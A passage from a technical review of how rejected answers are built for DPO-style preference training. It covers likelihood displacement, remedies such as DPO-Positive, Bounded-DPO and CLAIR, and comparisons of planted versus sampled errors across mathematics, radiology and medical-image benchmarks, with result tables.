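DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer in less similar pairs too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen answer's gain to −1 and the rejected answer's to −5. The difference is 4, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.4)=0.513$, down from 0.693 at the start. In the dosing illustration, with the usual mistake as the rejected answer, these gains mean the correct answer has fallen from 60% to 22% and the mistake from 38% to 0.3%. The remaining 78% has gone to answers outside the pair, and we can't tell from the loss which ones.

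Yuan and colleagues trace the fall to the way the two answers share the model's adjustable numbers. Let $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers, meaning the directions in which to change those numbers to raise each answer's log probability fastest. One small DPO step changes the chosen answer's log probability by about

$$C\left(\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2-\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle\right)$$

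where $C$ is positive, $\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient, and $\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If they overlap by more than the squared length of $\nabla_w$, the chosen answer loses probability. If they overlap by more than the squared length of $\nabla_l$, the rejected answer gains probability, which would be worse in safety training. The lead of the chosen answer grows in every case. When the team ran DPO on a dataset of summaries, both answers tended to become less likely.

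#### Which pairs cause it?

Pal and colleagues, who proposed a remedy in *Smaug* (2024), found that chosen answers became less likely in datasets whose paired answers differ by only a few edits. That would make minimal edits especially risky. But when Razin and colleagues trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the number of edits between the two answers didn't predict this drop. In almost every subset ranked by number of edits, the chosen answers became more likely.

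What did predict it was similarity inside the model. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues add up these lists over all the tokens of each answer, giving $h_w$ for the chosen answer and $h_l$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$\text{CHES}=\langle h_w,h_l\rangle-\lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score has the same form as the gradient condition, with the sign reversed. The probability of the chosen answers always fell more in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in subsets with low scores. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

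This means that counting changed words is a poor way to find the harmful pairs. It doesn't show that minimal edits are harmless, because UltraFeedback's answers come from many different models, so the subsets probably included few near-copies of the kind that corruption produces.

Displacement can reverse the meaning of a model's answers. In a test with one-word answers, Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. DPO moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two words. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one from the other can remove most of it.

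The same thing happened in safety training with sampled rejections. The team drew two answers to each unsafe request from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preferred refusals to compliance. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was not meant to make either model more helpful. Sampling from a model that usually behaves well produces many pairs of two refusals, whereas someone who deliberately writes a bad answer to go with a refusal can make the difference clear.

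A particular danger of invented mistakes is that training against them could make the model's usual mistake more common. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), when both answers in a pair lose probability, that probability tends to move to outputs the model was already confident about, which may include the usual mistake. A team can check for this by tracking the probability of known mistakes during training, as well as the loss.

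#### Remedies

Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The loss on one pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-g(y_w))\,]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with gains of −1 and −5, a $\lambda$ of 5 turns the expression in square brackets from 4 into −1. The loss is then 0.744, above its starting value, so training no longer counts this outcome as progress.

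Another remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, as the method in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* does. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that this term's effect stays equally strong while DPO's fades. With common settings, its effect on the chosen answer is at least ten times as strong as DPO's, so the model may move far from the reference model. They also criticise DPO-Positive because its loss can become very small if the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, even when the chosen answer's probability has hardly risen.

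Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the rejected answer can contribute. It replaces the model's probability for that answer with a mixture of the model's and the reference model's probabilities. If $\mu$ is the model's share of the mixture, the loss becomes

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-\ln(\mu\,e^{g(y_l)}+1-\mu)\,]\big)$$

With $\mu$ at 0.5, the rejected answer can add no more than ln 2, or 0.69, to the expression in square brackets, however improbable it becomes. Gains of −1 and −5 now give a loss of 0.709, again above the starting value. For training on a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if every step lowers the loss, the chosen answer keeps at least $1-\mu$ of its original probability, or half here.

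The experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The smaller model was also trained on reasoning data and tested on GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
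| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but it beat the next best method by less than a point, and the team ran each experiment only once. None of these datasets was built from planted errors, so a method that barely helps here might help more with near-identical pairs.

A team can also filter the data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. This raised the refusal rate more than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss did, although both prevented the collapse. With planted errors, such a filter might remove the close comparisons that the experts were paid to make. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes a different way of training on them. In its tests, Cal-DPO, another remedy for displacement, scored about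 half as well as ordinary DPO.

The problem is most serious where few answers are right. A model that becomes less likely to give one friendly greeting can use another, but when a mathematics problem has one correct result, most other answers are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Adding an error to a correct answer is also easiest in these subjects.

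### The case for on-policy answers

Sampling rejected answers from the model being trained targets the mistakes it actually makes. Those mistakes change during training, so only new samples can contain the current ones.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when new samples help. They began with a toy problem in which a model writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and receives a known reward. Training on older samples slowed learning considerably when the reference model rarely chose the best tokens, but did much less harm when those tokens were already likely.

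The same pattern appeared in language models rewarded for the length of their answers. When the goal was to write as little as possible, which the starting model seldom did, training on more recent samples gave shorter answers and faster progress. When the goal was to stay near the average length, using recent samples made little difference. In a more realistic test, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model that imitates human preferences, recent samples again gave better results.

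These experiments mostly used reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers. They don't show that a fixed set of sampled pairs is better than a fixed set of corrupted ones, since both go out of date once training begins. Tajwar and colleagues also compared methods that only imitate good answers with methods that also make bad answers less likely. Making bad answers less likely helped even when the answers were not newly sampled, which supports using rejected answers, whatever their source.

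Later work is less favourable to on-policy data. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained Mistral-Base on two sets of pairs, one made from its own answers and one from the answers of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far stronger model. The outside pairs gave a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, probably because the answers were much better. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned, outside data did worse than the models' own. Better answers may help a weak model more than the mismatch with its own outputs hurts it, while for a stronger model the mismatch may outweigh the benefit. Both answers in each pair came from the same source, though, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one.

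Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy rejected answers, meaning ones sampled from the model in training, into existing data. With good chosen answers, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. With poor chosen answers, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. The 4.9-point gain on AlpacaEval is larger than any the team got by changing the quality of the rejected answers, which suggests that where rejected answers come from may matter more than how bad they are. However, adding on-policy answers lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7 when the chosen answers were good.

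An expert can get part of the benefit of sampling by corrupting a correct answer written by the model being trained. Most of the rejected answer is then in the model's own words, and the expert writes only the error and its consequences. The chosen answer is the model's original, so it is fully on-policy.

### Improving an answer instead of corrupting it

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025) make close pairs in the opposite direction, by improving a flawed answer. Their method, CLAIR, takes an answer from the model in training as the rejected answer, and a stronger model revises it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen answer. The mistakes are therefore the model's own, and the two answers share much of their wording. In one example, the original answer miscounts some restaurants in Paris as two, and the revision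 changes the number to three and leaves most of the text alone.

To make the CLAIR dataset, GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts. Each revision became the chosen answer, and the original became the rejected one. Three other datasets used the same prompts for comparison. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo judged two answers from the Llama model. The second used judged answers from other models, most of them weaker than the Llama model. In the third, the rejected answer still came from the Llama model, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. Comparing the third dataset with CLAIR tests how much it helps to keep the chosen answer close to the rejected one, because the chosen answers in both come from the same strong model.

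The team also designed a new loss, APO-zero, that separately raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, so the chosen answer can't lose probability merely because the rejected answer loses more. The table shows how many percentage points the best of each model's 18 saved versions improved on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

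| How the pairs were made | DPO, June 2024 | APO-zero, June 2024 | DPO, August 2024 | APO-zero, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: own answer and its revision | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| Two own answers, judged | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Own answer and a new, stronger one | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

A strong model's answers were useful when they revised the old answer but harmful when they replaced it with a new one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a new answer differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to quality, and training can use any of these differences to lower the loss. This agrees with the experiment in *AIR*, where always preferring another model's answer to the model's own made the model worse. CLAIR's results also support the earlier suggestion that editing an answer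 avoids this problem.

CLAIR's advantage depended on the loss, however. With ordinary DPO, it did worse than judged pairs of the model's own answers on the June questions and about the same on the August ones, so a team that makes close pairs and trains on them with ordinary DPO may see little of the benefit. The 7.65 figure is also the best of 18 versions, which improved by 2.93 on average. On AlpacaEval 2, the judged pairs did better, with a best gain of 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR.

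CLAIR's revisions also change much more of an answer than planting a single error would. Turning one answer in a pair into the other took 1,108 single-character changes on average, compared with 1,258 for two separate answers from the Llama model. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to make answers clearer and more engaging as well as more correct, so many of the changes probably had nothing to do with mistakes. The ablation shows that moderately close pairs can work much better than loosely matched ones, but it doesn't test pairs that differ in only one fact.

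## Do corrupted rejections train better models than sampled ones?

So far, corrupted rejections haven't trained clearly better models than sampled ones. Results were nearly identical in the two fairest comparisons, where the sampled rejections came from the model itself and both kinds of pair used the same correct answers. Corruption did better where the competing rejections came from other models. Combining both kinds sometimes helped a little more.

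Scripts or language models made the errors in these comparisons, so the results are about automated corruption. Errors written by an expert might train better or worse models.

### Same correct answers, different wrong ones

The simplest comparison comes from Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained models to answer questions about radiology reports by copying the relevant words from the report. One question asks whether there are stones in the kidneys, ureters or bladder, and the correct answer is the phrase in the report that rules them out. The dataset, RadQA, has 4,878 training questions, some of which can't be answered from their reports.

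They made rejected answers in two ways. In the first, a script cut the correct answer short, extended it into the neighbouring words, picked an unrelated phrase, borrowed the answer to another question about the same report, or left the answer blank. They chose these errors based on mistakes they had seen the fine-tuned model make. In the second, they sampled from a model trained on half of the questions, had it answer all of them, and kept its wrong answers, then repeated this with the other half. The chosen answer was always the official one. After removing rejections that almost matched it, they had 3,716 pairs with script-made errors and between 3,089 and 3,280 with a model's own errors, depending on the model.

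The table shows F1 scores on 894 test questions. F1 here reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO, script's errors | DPO, model's own errors | DPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| T5-3B | 72.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Flan-T5-3B | 76.4 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 77.4 |

Al Nahian and Kavuluru conclude that the model's own errors work better than the script's because they reflect the model's particular weaknesses. But the largest difference is less than 0.3 points, far too small to support that conclusion on a test of this size. When they counted only answers that matched the official one exactly, training on the script's errors gave slightly better results for the two larger models.

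The script may have done well because its rules imitated the model's real mistakes. Some of its rejected answers would also satisfy most readers. For example, one gives the full correct answer about the kidney stones and adds that both kidneys look normal. Training against such an answer teaches the model where to stop copying, but little about which answers are correct. The result may therefore not apply to longer answers that a model writes in its own words.

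#### Editing the model's own solutions

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* allows a similar comparison in mathematics. For each of about 9,000 problems, the team sampled five solutions from the model being trained and randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution as the sampled pair.

The same model then inserted an error into each step of the correct solution, such as a miscalculation, a wrong value or a missing term. Each edit changed only about ten tokens, and a filter removed edits that changed too much. An edited pair compares a correct step with its altered version, while a sampled pair compares two whole solutions. The team used one edited pair per problem for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To guard against likelihood displacement, it added a fine-tuning term that applied only when the chosen text was less likely under the model being trained than under the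 reference model.

The next table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. MATH contains competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Pairs used in training | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH | Llama-3.1, GSM8K | Llama-3.1, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Sampled only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
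| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Models trained on edited pairs and models trained on sampled pairs never scored more than 0.4 points apart. Adding the edited pairs to the sampled ones raised Qwen2's score by 1.7 points on MATH and 0.1 on GSM8K, and Llama-3.1's by 1.1 on each test. When the team repeated the Qwen2 experiment with about 15,000 other problems, the combination again beat sampled pairs alone, by about one point on each test.

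The combined set is larger, so some of the gain could come from having more data. But adding data made results worse in two other experiments. One trained Qwen2 on more edited pairs per problem. The other sampled more solutions per problem, which brought more problems into the training set. The team suspects the added problems were ones the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

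Ordinary fine-tuning on the same correct solutions, without rejected answers, produced most of the improvement in mathematics. It took Qwen2 to 59.1 on MATH, higher than DPO with either kind of pair alone and 0.8 points below DPO with both. The rejected answers mattered much more outside mathematics. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on logic puzzles from 21.5 to 12.5 and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 43.9 to 31.1. Training on both kinds of pair gave 23.2 and 47.5, and training on sampled pairs alone gave 20.8 and 45.1.

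Training on planted errors also seems to have reduced those kinds of error in particular. The team had GPT-4o identify the first error in each of Qwen2's wrong solutions to the MATH problems, and its answers matched a manual check in 46 of 50 cases. Training on sampled pairs alone didn't reduce the number of wrong substitutions or missing terms, but adding edited pairs did. Misunderstandings of the problem, which the team had not planted, became more common with either kind of training.

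### Sampled answers from other models

Corruption looks better when the competing answers come from a different model. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, whose written solutions average four or five steps. They turned each step into a separate pair, with the problem and the steps so far as the prompt and the next correct step as the chosen answer.

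To make rejected steps, a script replaced every digit with a random one. "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" became "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". These errors are very unrealistic. In the problem, Natalia sold 48 clips in April, so the 32 has no basis, and 32 divided by 4 isn't 19.

The alternative was to have a weaker model write the next step, but such models often get a single step of school arithmetic right. In one example, Llama-2-7B-chat correctly worked out that Natalia had sold 24 clips in May, and its step would still have become the rejected answer. Lahlou and colleagues therefore scrambled the digits in the weaker models' steps as well, and found that this was essential. Both kinds of rejected step thus contain random digits, and they differ in whether the words come from the correct solution or from another model. The experiment therefore doesn't compare planted errors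 with natural ones.

The table shows the results for Falcon2-11B. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| Fine-tuning on the correct steps | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| Then DPO: correct step, digits scrambled | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Then DPO: Gemma-2B-it's step, digits scrambled | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
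| Then DPO: Llama-7B's step, digits scrambled | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Then DPO: Falcon2-11B's own step, digits scrambled | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |

Scrambling the correct step gave the best result on both mathematics tests. On GSM8K, it beat using Llama-7B's steps by 2.8 points, or 37 of the 1,319 questions. Training on steps from Gemma-2B-it, the smallest model, left Falcon2 worse at GSM8K than it had been after fine-tuning. Falcon2's own steps, written after a first round of DPO, worked no better than Llama-7B's on GSM8K.

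On ARC-Challenge, Llama-7B's steps gave higher accuracy than scrambled digits. Lahlou and colleagues suspect that science questions require skills that training on wrong digits doesn't develop. But the difference is only 12 of 1,172 questions and could be chance. AQuA is even smaller, with 254 questions. The advantage of scrambled digits on mathematics is more convincing because it appeared again when the team trained on AQuA's own problems. With that training data, scrambled correct steps gave 57.70% accuracy on GSM8K and 37.40% on AQuA, compared with 55.57% and 33.86% for Llama-7B's steps.

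Random digits may have worked because the two steps have identical wording. The model can't lower the loss by learning to prefer the style of GSM8K's solutions, so it has to learn from the numbers. A weaker model's step also differs in phrasing and length, which may have given the model the same kind of shortcut as in the experiments from *AIR* and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

A small additional test is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' analysis of shared text after an error. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.3 to 57.0 when each rejected answer was a corrupted step followed by all the remaining correct steps. But fine-tuning on several steps at once did 0.6 points worse than fine-tuning on single steps, so the shared ending may explain only part of the fall.

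The scores are probably a little too high, because the team chose its training settings by their accuracy on the GSM8K test questions. This choice shouldn't have favoured the scrambled correct steps, since the last round of tuning used the steps from Llama-7B.

#### Planted errors against second-best answers

*SeaPO* extends the comparison beyond mathematics. Its baseline is UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. For each prompt, *SeaPO* used the highest-scoring answer as the good example and a random one of the other three as the bad example. For the planted-error dataset, it kept the same good examples and had the model being trained rewrite copies of them as bad examples, adding a factual or calculation error, a flaw in the logic, or an invented claim. It trained on both datasets with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples.

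The prompts, the good answers and the training method were therefore the same. But the original bad answers came from other models, so this doesn't test sampling from the model in training. They also weren't necessarily wrong. Qwen2.5-72B found logical errors in 11,249 of the original bad answers and 45,815 of the rewritten ones. Any advantage from training on the rewritten answers may be partly because they contained an error and many of the original ones didn't.

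| Test | Llama3-8B before | Llama3-8B, other models' answers | Llama3-8B, planted errors | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B, other models' answers | Qwen2.5-7B, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 28.0 | 28.1 | 25.8 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 75.1 | 75.3 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.5 | 67.6 | 62.9 | 67.5 | 59.4 | 67.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 75.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 88.6 |
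| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 51.8 | 56.3 | 66.1 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 70.9 |

The two TruthfulQA rows show different scores for the same multiple-choice questions. MC1 is ordinary accuracy, and MC2 measures how much of the model's probability goes to the true options. Planted errors raised both scores by a lot, but Llama3-8B became worse at mathematics and reasoning. Its reported overall average rose from 57.3 to 60.9, but that average counts TruthfulQA twice. Over the other five tests, its average fell from 62.6 to 61.0.

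The Qwen models did better on the same five tests. The average rose from 69.7 to 72.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model shown here and from 75.6 to 78.3 for the 14-billion-parameter one, but barely changed for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The largest Qwen model gained only one point on TruthfulQA's MC1, the test where the smaller models gained most.

The TruthfulQA gains may also overstate how much more truthful the models became. A model does well on the MC2 version if it gives true statements a higher probability than false ones, and training on a good answer and a falsified copy of it teaches almost the same comparison. A model can get better at this comparison without making fewer false statements when it writes freely, and none of the tests measured how truthful the models were when writing freely.

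Planted errors beat UltraFeedback's answers, which come from other models, under DPO as well as KTO. Qwen2.5-7B's overall average was 69.4 with planted errors and 64.8 with UltraFeedback's answers under DPO, compared with 70.2 and 65.7 under KTO. But the training method made a large difference for scrambled digits. Lahlou and colleagues got 58.91 on GSM8K with DPO but only 54.59 with KTO, which left Falcon2 at its starting score. KTO doesn't use the pairing between a correct step and its corrupted copy, and for edits this small the pairing may carry most of the information.

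### Medical images

In medicine, the evidence on corruption conflicts. In *MMedPO*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about scans and other medical images. The preferred answer was always the reference answer. To get the rejected answer, the team sampled several answers from LLaVA-Med, and GPT-4o selected the one that most clearly contradicted the reference. If none was wrong enough, GPT-4o wrote a false version of the reference instead.

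This is a sensible way to deal with the shortage of wrong samples described earlier, because it uses the model's own errors when there are any and corrupted answers otherwise. But Zhu and colleagues also added pairs with identical text in which one of the two images had noise over the diseased area, and they gave more weight to pairs whose wrong answer several medical language models rated as clinically relevant.

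The full method raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on closed questions in SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, from 61.3% to 73.1%, while ordinary DPO reached 62.0%. Much of this gain came from the altered images. Averaged over open and closed questions, the model scored 57.6 on SLAKE when trained only on the pairs with wrong text and 60.9 when trained only on the pairs with altered images. On a second set, VQA-RAD, the wrong text did better, with 48.7 against 47.0. Removing the clinical weighting lowered the wrong-text score on SLAKE to 55.7. The experiments don't separate the effect of the answers that LLaVA-Med got wrong from the effect of the ones that GPT-4o falsified.

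A later benchmark found much smaller benefits. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of making preference pairs on LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, using the same 10,000 instructions per model each time. On image questions, LLaVA-Med scored 40.1% when trained with their version of Zhu and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4o wrote all the wrong answers, and 41.0% with plain fine-tuning.

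Two of the nine methods allow a comparison between corruption and sampling. In one, GPT-4o inserted false statements into the reference answer to create the rejected answer, and the original reference was the chosen answer. In the other, the team sampled 20 answers from the model being trained, then chose the one worded most like the reference and rejected the one worded least like it. The two methods therefore differ in their chosen answers as well as their rejected ones, and similar wording is a weak sign of medical accuracy.

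| Model and training | Image questions, % correct | Captions, % of content covered | X-ray reports, % of content covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, before | 38.7 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 41.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO, GPT-4o's errors | 41.3 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| DPO, own answers | 39.0 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, before | 49.1 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 51.9 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
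| DPO, GPT-4o's errors | 53.2 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| DPO, own answers | 52.7 | 21.0 | 22.1 |

Using GPT-4o's errors as rejected answers worked better than sampling on image questions, but fine-tuning on the reference answers alone gave most of the same gain. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from the extra training on good answers, as the mathematics results above also suggest. HuatuoGPT-Vision performed almost the same on captions and reports with every method.

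Corruption did worse than sampling most clearly on LLaVA-Med's X-ray reports. The reports covered less of the reference content after training on GPT-4o's errors, and more after training on the model's own answers. The planted errors may not have caused the fall, since fine-tuning on the same reference answers lowered coverage by as much. But another method raised coverage to 17.7 using those references as chosen answers and the model's own answers to noised images as rejected ones, so the references can't be the whole explanation either.

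#### What the experts saw

Two experts also examined 40 captions and 40 X-ray reports from four versions of LLaVA-Med, and their findings are more favourable to planted errors. The original model seriously misread the image in 82.5% of its captions, compared with 85% after fine-tuning and 50% after DPO with errors planted by GPT-4o. In the X-ray reports, the rate was 82.5% for the original model, 77.5% after fine-tuning and 57.5% after DPO. Minor misreadings in captions rose from 7.5% to 30%, so some of the serious mistakes seem to have been replaced by milder ones.

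The automatic scores would not have revealed this, because they measure how much of the reference a model's text covers or contradicts and give serious and trivial misreadings the same weight. The experts didn't assess the version trained on its own sampled answers, so this part of the study shows an advantage over fine-tuning but doesn't compare corruption with sampling. Even with only 40 captions per version, the fall from 33 or 34 serious misreadings to 20 is too large to dismiss as chance.

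#### Style and the choice of loss

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found that when the chosen answers were references written in a distinct, concise style and the rejected answers were not, the model learned to match the references' length. It became better at telling chosen from rejected answers, but its answers did not become more medically accurate.

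To avoid this, they built both answers from the model's own text. If the model's answer was wrong, they replaced only the false phrases and used the corrected version as the chosen answer. If it was right, they changed a phrase into a plausible falsehood and used the result as the rejected answer. This combines corruption with correction, the approach D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, and yields a close pair whether or not the model made a mistake.

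They also changed the loss so that it rewarded only the words that differed between the two answers. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model from 2025, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on SLAKE's open questions from 56.2% to 50.8%, while the new method raised it to 60.3%. RRPO, an older method that also rewards only the differing words, reached 60.1%. These experiments compared training methods rather than corrupted and sampled rejections. But they suggest that a study using ordinary DPO may underestimate the value of close pairs, because the results depend so much on whether the loss can focus on the error.

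### Does it matter which errors go in?

Specifying the type of error has made little difference in mathematics. The main experiment in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* used five types of error, based on the model's own mistakes, and Qwen2 scored 59.9 on MATH. It scored 59.7 when the detailed prompts were replaced with a general instruction to put an error into the step without mentioning it. Concentrating on one type gave slightly lower scores, from 58.6 to 59.0. A model that edits its own work may choose plausible places for errors without being told which kind to make.

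The team behind *SeaPO* ran a broader version of this test on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Planted errors | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | TruthfulQA, MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.2 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 42.4 |
| Any error | 56.6 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 55.6 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| Invented claims | 53.7 | 74.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Logic in half, correctness in half | 52.9 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
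| Logic in half, invented claims in half | 52.5 | 77.5 | 67.4 | 62.8 |
| One of the three types per answer | 56.5 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 60.2 |
| All three types in every answer | 55.8 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 50.2 |

Invented claims helped most on TruthfulQA, as one would expect. The mathematics results are harder to explain. Unspecified errors gave the best MATH score. Errors of fact and calculation lowered the GSM8K score by nearly three points, though they ought to be the most relevant to school arithmetic. An even mix of these and logical errors raised it by more than seven. Scores can easily vary by a few points between training runs, and the errors may also change habits such as how much working the model writes out. The team notes that invented claims tended to go with noticeably shorter outputs, which can hurt on problems that need several steps.

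How wrong the rejected answer was also affected the results. In a separate test, the overall average was 66.4 with minor errors, 67.4 with moderate ones and 68.5 with major ones, but only 64.4 when the rejected answers were almost entirely wrong, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the worst of 200 sampled answers isn't the best one to reject. But the gains were uneven, and the GSM8K score fell at every level of severity.

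The size of the model that planted the errors mattered less, unless that model was very small. Errors from Qwen2.5-7B itself gave an average of 70.2, and errors from a model with ten times as many parameters gave 71.0. Errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 66.4. Most of that drop was on TruthfulQA, perhaps because the small model's falsehoods were easy to spot.

The best evidence for choosing errors carefully comes from Kim and colleagues. The two experts found four recurring kinds of mistake in LLaVA-Med's answers. The model misidentified the type of image, confused left and right or other positions, named the wrong part of the body, or described a location too vaguely. The team listed keywords for each kind and had GPT-4o replace a matching word in the reference answer with a plausible wrong one, such as "left" for "right". GPT-4o had to keep the other clinical details, the length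 and the tone the same.

After DPO on 10,000 of these pairs, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on image questions was 45.5%, compared with 41.3% using GPT-4o's unrestricted errors and 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier methods. Accuracy improved on questions about all four kinds of mistake, rising from 10.0% to 20.8% on those about precise location. Adding altered images to the pairs made no further difference.

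Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to using expert knowledge to design rejected answers, though the experts only identified the types of mistake and GPT-4o made every edit. The result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing those types, because the targeted pairs also had tighter edits than the unrestricted ones and used only reference answers that contained one of the team's keywords. Those reference answers may have taught the model more about image types, sides and body parts, regardless of what was in the rejected answers. Fine-tuning on the same reference answers would have tested this, but the benchmark's fine-tuned model used the original 10,000 instructions.

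### Mixing corrupted and sampled rejections

A mixture of planted and natural errors should work better than either alone if they teach the model different things. The mathematics results for Qwen2 and Llama-3.1 support this. Wrong substitutions and missing terms also became less common, which suggests that the mixture helps because sampled solutions show the model its full range of mistakes, while edited steps draw attention to small errors that comparing whole solutions can obscure.

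Elsewhere, mixing has been less reliable. For the radiology questions, combining the script's errors with the model's own raised T5-3B's score by almost a point but didn't improve the other two models. When Lahlou and colleagues combined scrambled correct steps with scrambled steps from Llama-7B, Falcon2 scored 56.55 on GSM8K, well below its 58.91 with scrambled correct steps alone. Falcon2's ARC-Challenge score of 77.47 was the highest so far, though the improvement again amounted to only a handful of questions.

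Adding more rejected steps of the same kind produced a similar pattern. With three scrambled versions of each correct step instead of one, the GSM8K score rose slightly, from 58.91 to 59.29. With three steps from Llama-7B, it fell from 56.10 to 54.51, and with three from Gemma-2B-it, from 53.68 to 51.40. The value of a mixture therefore depends on the rejected answers in it, and those from a weaker model can cancel out the benefit of the planted errors.

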